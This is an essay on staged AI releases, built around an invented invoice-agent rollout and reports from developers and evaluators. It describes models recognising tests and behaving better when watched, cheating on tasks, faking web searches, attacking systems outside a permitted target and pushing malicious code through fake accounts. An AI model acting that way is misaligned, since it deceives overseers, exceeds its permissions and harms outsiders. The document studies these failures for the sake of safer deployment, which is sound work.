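A staged release limits how many people a bad model can reach. The developer learns little from it unless somebody predicts the results of each stage in advance and some users keep the old version for comparison. With those additions, a release becomes a form of active adaptive management. The example below is invented, but a developer could run such a release with methods large software companies already use.

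### An invented rollout

A company sells an AI agent that answers email and pays invoices for 200,000 small firms, and it wants to replace the agent with a new version. Before the release, the product team predicts in writing that owners will correct the new agent 30 per cent less often. The safety team predicts that the new agent will make more payments without the required approval. Both predictions concern risks on the company's register.

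The company also tracks 20 indicators that it chose without any particular danger in mind. They include the length of emails, the number of suppliers each firm uses, and the share of invoices whose amount changes before payment.

A computer assigns the firms at random. One in ten keeps the old version for six months as a control, and the rest get the new one in four-week stages. The rollout stops automatically if any of the 20 indicators differs from the controls by more than three standard errors. Someone outside the product team then investigates, and only the head of safety can restart the rollout, after giving written reasons. If the indicators are independent, a harmless version has about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each stage.

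Nobody has foreseen that the new agent gives in too easily. Its training rewarded finishing tasks quickly, so it accepts a supplier's first explanation of an odd charge. With the old version, 4 per cent of invoices change before payment. With the new one, 3.7 per cent do. Firms vary widely on this measure, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so the standard error of the difference between n firms with the new agent and the 20,000 controls is

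8 × √(1/n + 1/20,000)

| Stage | Firms with the new agent | Difference that stops the rollout | Chance that this failure stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.56 points | 8% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.24 points | 77% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 0.19 points | 97% |

After four weeks the rollout looks fine because owners are making fewer corrections and unapproved payments have not increased. In week eight the invoice indicator crosses its threshold and the rollout stops. By then 20,000 firms have been overpaying some suppliers for at least a month, but 160,000 others have avoided it.

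The product team offers an innocent explanation: the new agent reads invoices more accurately and raises fewer pointless queries. To check, the investigator runs a two-day test of both versions on the same 10,000 stored invoices, some with planted errors, with another model playing the supplier. Both versions spot the errors equally often, but the new one drops most of its queries after a single reply.

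The experiment misses two other effects. A few suppliers have noticed how easily the agent pays and have begun adding small charges to every invoice. Control firms receive these invoices too, so the comparison understates the harm. To measure the full harm, the company would have to give the new agent to every firm in some towns and none in others, and even that would capture only the charges added by local suppliers. Bookkeepers who no longer see disputed invoices may also lose the habit of checking them. This could take two years to become visible, and the control group will be gone after six months.

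### Forecasts and stages in real releases

OpenAI has already tried the prediction step. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had a new model write its own. They measured how often the new answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and used those rates as forecasts. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, but the forecasts used a method that the team had changed after the model's release.

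Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, simply predicting no change was about as accurate overall. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error was no lower. The American duck programme's models did no better against a similar rule.

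One failure in the study had not been on any list. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. When the team later ran an automated audit on a simulated release of that model, the audit detected this "calculator hacking", so it would have revealed the problem before release. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

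The team's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was then for calculator hacking. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The forecast was wrong mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Listing a failure did not guarantee a good estimate of how often it would happen.

Developers already release models in stages too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and internal use was restricted at first. Automatic monitoring alerted people who could stop its work. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a first release to a limited set of organisations, then to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, with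 general release planned within weeks.

These stages reduce exposure, but they are weak experiments for finding the unexpected. Trusted partners are not a random sample of the public, and a stage lasting a few days would have ended long before the invoice failure became visible.

### Adaptive regulation and the old obstacles

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The EU AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) treats them as a way for regulators to learn. It argues that lawmakers cannot remove all legal uncertainty in advance, and that some of it is useful because people have to work out what an abstract requirement means in practice.

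Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox in 2016, and economists later found that firms that entered it raised about 15 per cent more capital than firms that did not. The extra capital helps the firms, but the finding does not show whether the regulator discovered anything or changed a rule. Like the proposal to study salmon recovery at a few spawning sites, sandboxes are also too small to reveal effects that need many participants, such as suppliers padding their invoices.

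Scheduled revision, such as California's yearly review of safety frameworks, is simpler. Companies sometimes change their judgement after a surprise. In 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Such a rating is hard to score because nobody can say how many incidents "very low" implied. Reviewers would learn more by comparing numerical forecasts with results.

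Under planned adaptation, a government commits to a date for each revision and to gathering evidence for it. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common pollutants every five years. The agency has often been late, but it cut the annual limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 to 12 in 2012. It could draw on a national network of monitors and a large body of health research, but AI regulators have much less to work with.

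Mengesha, who proposed the registry of response plans, recommends robust decision making for cases where nobody can agree on probabilities. Analysts test a policy against hundreds of plausible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. This can expose a policy that works only if one forecast is right. But the futures come from a model, so a process the model omits is missing from all of them, as the whelks were from the lobster forecast.

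Other proposals are broader. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends that governments treat AI rules as provisional, judge them by their effects on the whole system and let institutions change them in response. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) predicts that effective regulation will depend less on one exhaustive statute than on compatible instruments such as reporting duties, evaluation standards and reviews linked to capability thresholds.

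Most of these ideas face the obstacles that stalled ecological programmes. Mengesha expects companies to resist explicit triggers because they limit managers' discretion, much as fisheries officials disliked admitting uncertainty. Tracking indicators also requires steady funding, and without it the tracking becomes occasional. Firms that must invest under a rule want the rule to stay the same, as American landowners did.

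The cases differ most clearly in how much authority the experimenter has. A company can order a staged rollout of its own product and reverse much of it, so it is in a similar position to the agency that sets duck seasons. A regulator comparing two rules for AI developers would need the cooperation of companies, other agencies and perhaps courts, as in the Everglades. Release experiments are therefore much easier to start inside companies, where the people in charge also have the strongest reasons to explain away a bad result.

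### Copies, replays and controls

In other respects, AI developers have an advantage over ecologists. They can test two models on the same tasks, whereas a fisheries agency cannot run the same year twice with different quotas. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour with Astra and 73 with Sol. The tasks were identical, so a change in what people asked for cannot explain the difference. Flags for one behaviour, searching for passwords and other credentials, increased even though the total fell, which is a reason to publish the count for each category.

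AI systems are easy to copy, which strengthens the case for controls and replication. Both were inadequate in most of the experiments that Walters helped to plan. Copying also helps when people disagree about what to try. Williams and Brown distinguish sequential trials, in which everyone must agree on the next action, from parallel trials, which test different people's proposals at the same time in different places. Managers of the Colorado River can't run parallel trials because there is only one river, but an AI developer can give one group of users an agent that asks permission often and another group an agent that rarely asks.

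However, Williams and colleagues regenerated only one answer in each conversation, so their replays do not capture how users would have reacted to it. The invoice failure would probably show up in a replay with a simulated supplier, but no replay of old conversations would include suppliers who had learned to exploit the new agent.

A repeated test can also become too specific, and a developer that relies on it alone may think a problem is solved when it is not. After a serious incident involving its earlier models and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would attack systems outside its permitted target. OpenAI reported that Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, then tried a different simulated scenario, in which Astra attacked open-source software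 projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

### Models that recognise a test

Some wild animals avoid traps after one capture, and a population estimate that ignores this comes out too high. The problem is more serious in AI testing because a language model, unlike these animals, can sometimes work out that it is being tested and reason about what the testers want to see.

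In OpenAI's replay, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. Written recognition therefore does not explain the improvement, although unwritten recognition might. The safety lab Apollo Research, which had three days to test Astra, saw written signs in 41 to 51 per cent of its samples and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

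Later models have shown more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that awareness of being tested seemed to shape a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic's figures are based on the models' internal activity as well as their words. The blogger criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

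One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a few days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

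Some arithmetic shows why it matters. Imagine a model that misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks, recognises 60 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its rate in tests will be

5% × (1 − 0.6) = 2%

If its successor misbehaves in 1 per cent of tests, the developer may have halved the real rate of misbehaviour, or the real rate may still be 5 per cent and the new model may recognise 80 per cent of tests. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two possible causes have changed together, as warmer seas and hatchery releases did in British Columbia.

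A small trial before release is less informative if the model can recognise that it is being tested, though it otherwise looks like the safest ecological practice to borrow. This makes monitoring in ordinary use more valuable, because a model is less likely to mistake ordinary use for a test. It also favours tests built from real conversations. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9 per cent of traditional test runs as tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations. On all three of their measures, results from simulated releases were within a factor of 2.6 of those from real use.

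### People who respond to the rules

Ecologists also manage systems that respond to them. When a reef closes, for example, fishers fish elsewhere. AI developers face quicker and more deliberate responses. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) warns that developers and users react strategically to rules, and that their individually reasonable reactions can add up to regulatory arbitrage, harm that moves elsewhere, or "compliance theatre".

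Attackers are the extreme case. If the invoice company published its exact stopping rule, a fraudster could keep each theft small enough to stay under it. Fixed thresholds and a fixed list of indicators are therefore less reliable for AI than for ducks, which can't learn the rules and adjust to them. The company can rotate some indicators and tell only an outside auditor what they are. But secrecy makes it harder for the public to check that the company obeyed its own rule, so the company should at least give the auditor the full rule before the rollout.

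Adaptation also spoils control groups, as the padded invoices did. Comparing whole towns or industries then becomes more useful, though it requires more users and takes longer.

### New models in weeks, social effects in years

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, about ten weeks after version 5.1. At that pace, a company would release five versions a year. The shift to grassland on the Portal desert plots took twelve years to appear, and an experiment that long would far outlast any one AI model.

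The "treatment" can change partway through an experiment, even within a single version. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's time in service than between neighbouring models. Updates to standing instructions and other adjustments may account for some of this variation.

The difference in speed rules out long experiments on a particular model, but not on a policy. A company could randomly assign volunteers to use either its newest agent or one that is always a year old, and follow both groups for five years. New releases would not interrupt the experiment, because it would compare two speeds of adoption. The results would be imperfect, since the older agent would need security fixes and many volunteers would probably leave for a competitor. Governments could more easily fund long-term monitoring of things that outlast any model, such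 as how well bookkeepers spot a false invoice without help. Lindenmayer and colleagues' advice to keep studies going for decades is therefore more important for AI's social effects, though it is useless for individual models.

### Who holds the records

Newfoundland's inshore fishers could check the official cod estimates against their own catches, but people outside an AI company see little beyond their own conversations. The developer holds the other data and decides what others may examine.

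Outside reviewers have often depended on what the company gave them. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026) assessed how well it could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and had ten business days of access to run a few tests itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any of it, although it redacted nothing. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

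Developers' records can be very useful when somebody searches them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the set in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Ecologists cannot search a forest's past this way. But the fourth incident had gone unnoticed for seven months, and it was found because the company was preparing to show its records to outsiders.

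Cheap storage makes it easier to keep samples for later questions. But the developer controls the records, which makes independent replication harder, and ecologists rely on replication to catch one another's mistakes. Public data can partly fill the gap. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts using OpenAI's own recent data. An outsider could use public data to check a company's broad claims, but probably not to discover a rare failure in a new product.

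### Failures that allow no second trial

Staging reduces harm in proportion to the number of users only when each failure hurts a limited number of people. A model that escaped its developer's control might do as much damage from one conversation as from a thousand. Take a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, in a service that will eventually handle 100 million a day. A first stage with 1 per cent of the traffic has 1 million conversations a day, so the chance of at least one failure in four weeks is

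1 − e^(−0.1 × 28) ≈ 94%

The small stage would delay the disaster by a few days or weeks. A simulated release of 1 million conversations beforehand would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including the failure. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but they admit that this would not be enough if a new model's abilities create dangers that old conversations do not bring out.

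Mengesha argues that learning by doing is undesirable or infeasible for the most dangerous failures, because they could be more severe and leave less time to respond. Ecologists reached a similar limit in the Everglades, where a trial flood might have wiped out a bird that lived nowhere else. Developers therefore cannot use active adaptive management on live systems to learn about any failure they could not contain or survive. Wide margins, strong isolation and the option of not releasing a model become more important, because none of them requires the failure to happen first.

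Isolation can fail as well. In the four incidents Anthropic described, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. A simulated trial is therefore safer than a live one only if somebody has checked that the simulation is isolated.

### Consent

AISI deliberately included internet access in its test of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Like the suppliers and bookkeepers in the invoice example, the people affected had not volunteered for a safety test.

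People objected to experiments on the public before these models existed. In 2014 researchers revealed that Facebook had spent a week changing the mix of emotional posts shown to about 689,000 people without asking for their specific consent. The measured effect was tiny, but many people were angry that the company had tried to alter their moods at all.

Defenders of release experiments can reply that giving everyone a new model at once exposes more people and teaches the company less. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. That objection is hard to justify if nobody knows which policy is better. But the defence fails once the company has good reason to think one version is worse, because randomising a harm does not excuse it. It also fails if the company would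 not have released the new version without the experiment.

Informed consent is difficult for unlisted failures because the company cannot describe them in advance. It can still tell users that a version is new and may fail in unfamiliar ways, and explain how they can leave, what would stop the trial and who will pay for losses. The EU AI Act sets comparable conditions for testing certain high-risk systems in the real world outside a regulatory sandbox. Participants must give informed consent, except in some police work, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last up to six months and be extended once, by up to six more. The time limit protects participants, but it also prevents the test from showing effects that take years to appear.

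Replays avoid much of this difficulty. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and no user received the new answers. Developers therefore have an ethical as well as a practical reason to replay first, and to experiment on live users only to learn what a replay cannot show. The invoice company can hardly get individual consent from outsiders such as its suppliers, because it cannot know in advance whom its agent will contact. It can still limit what the agent may do to them, tell them when they are dealing with an agent, and compensate them when the agent causes them a loss.
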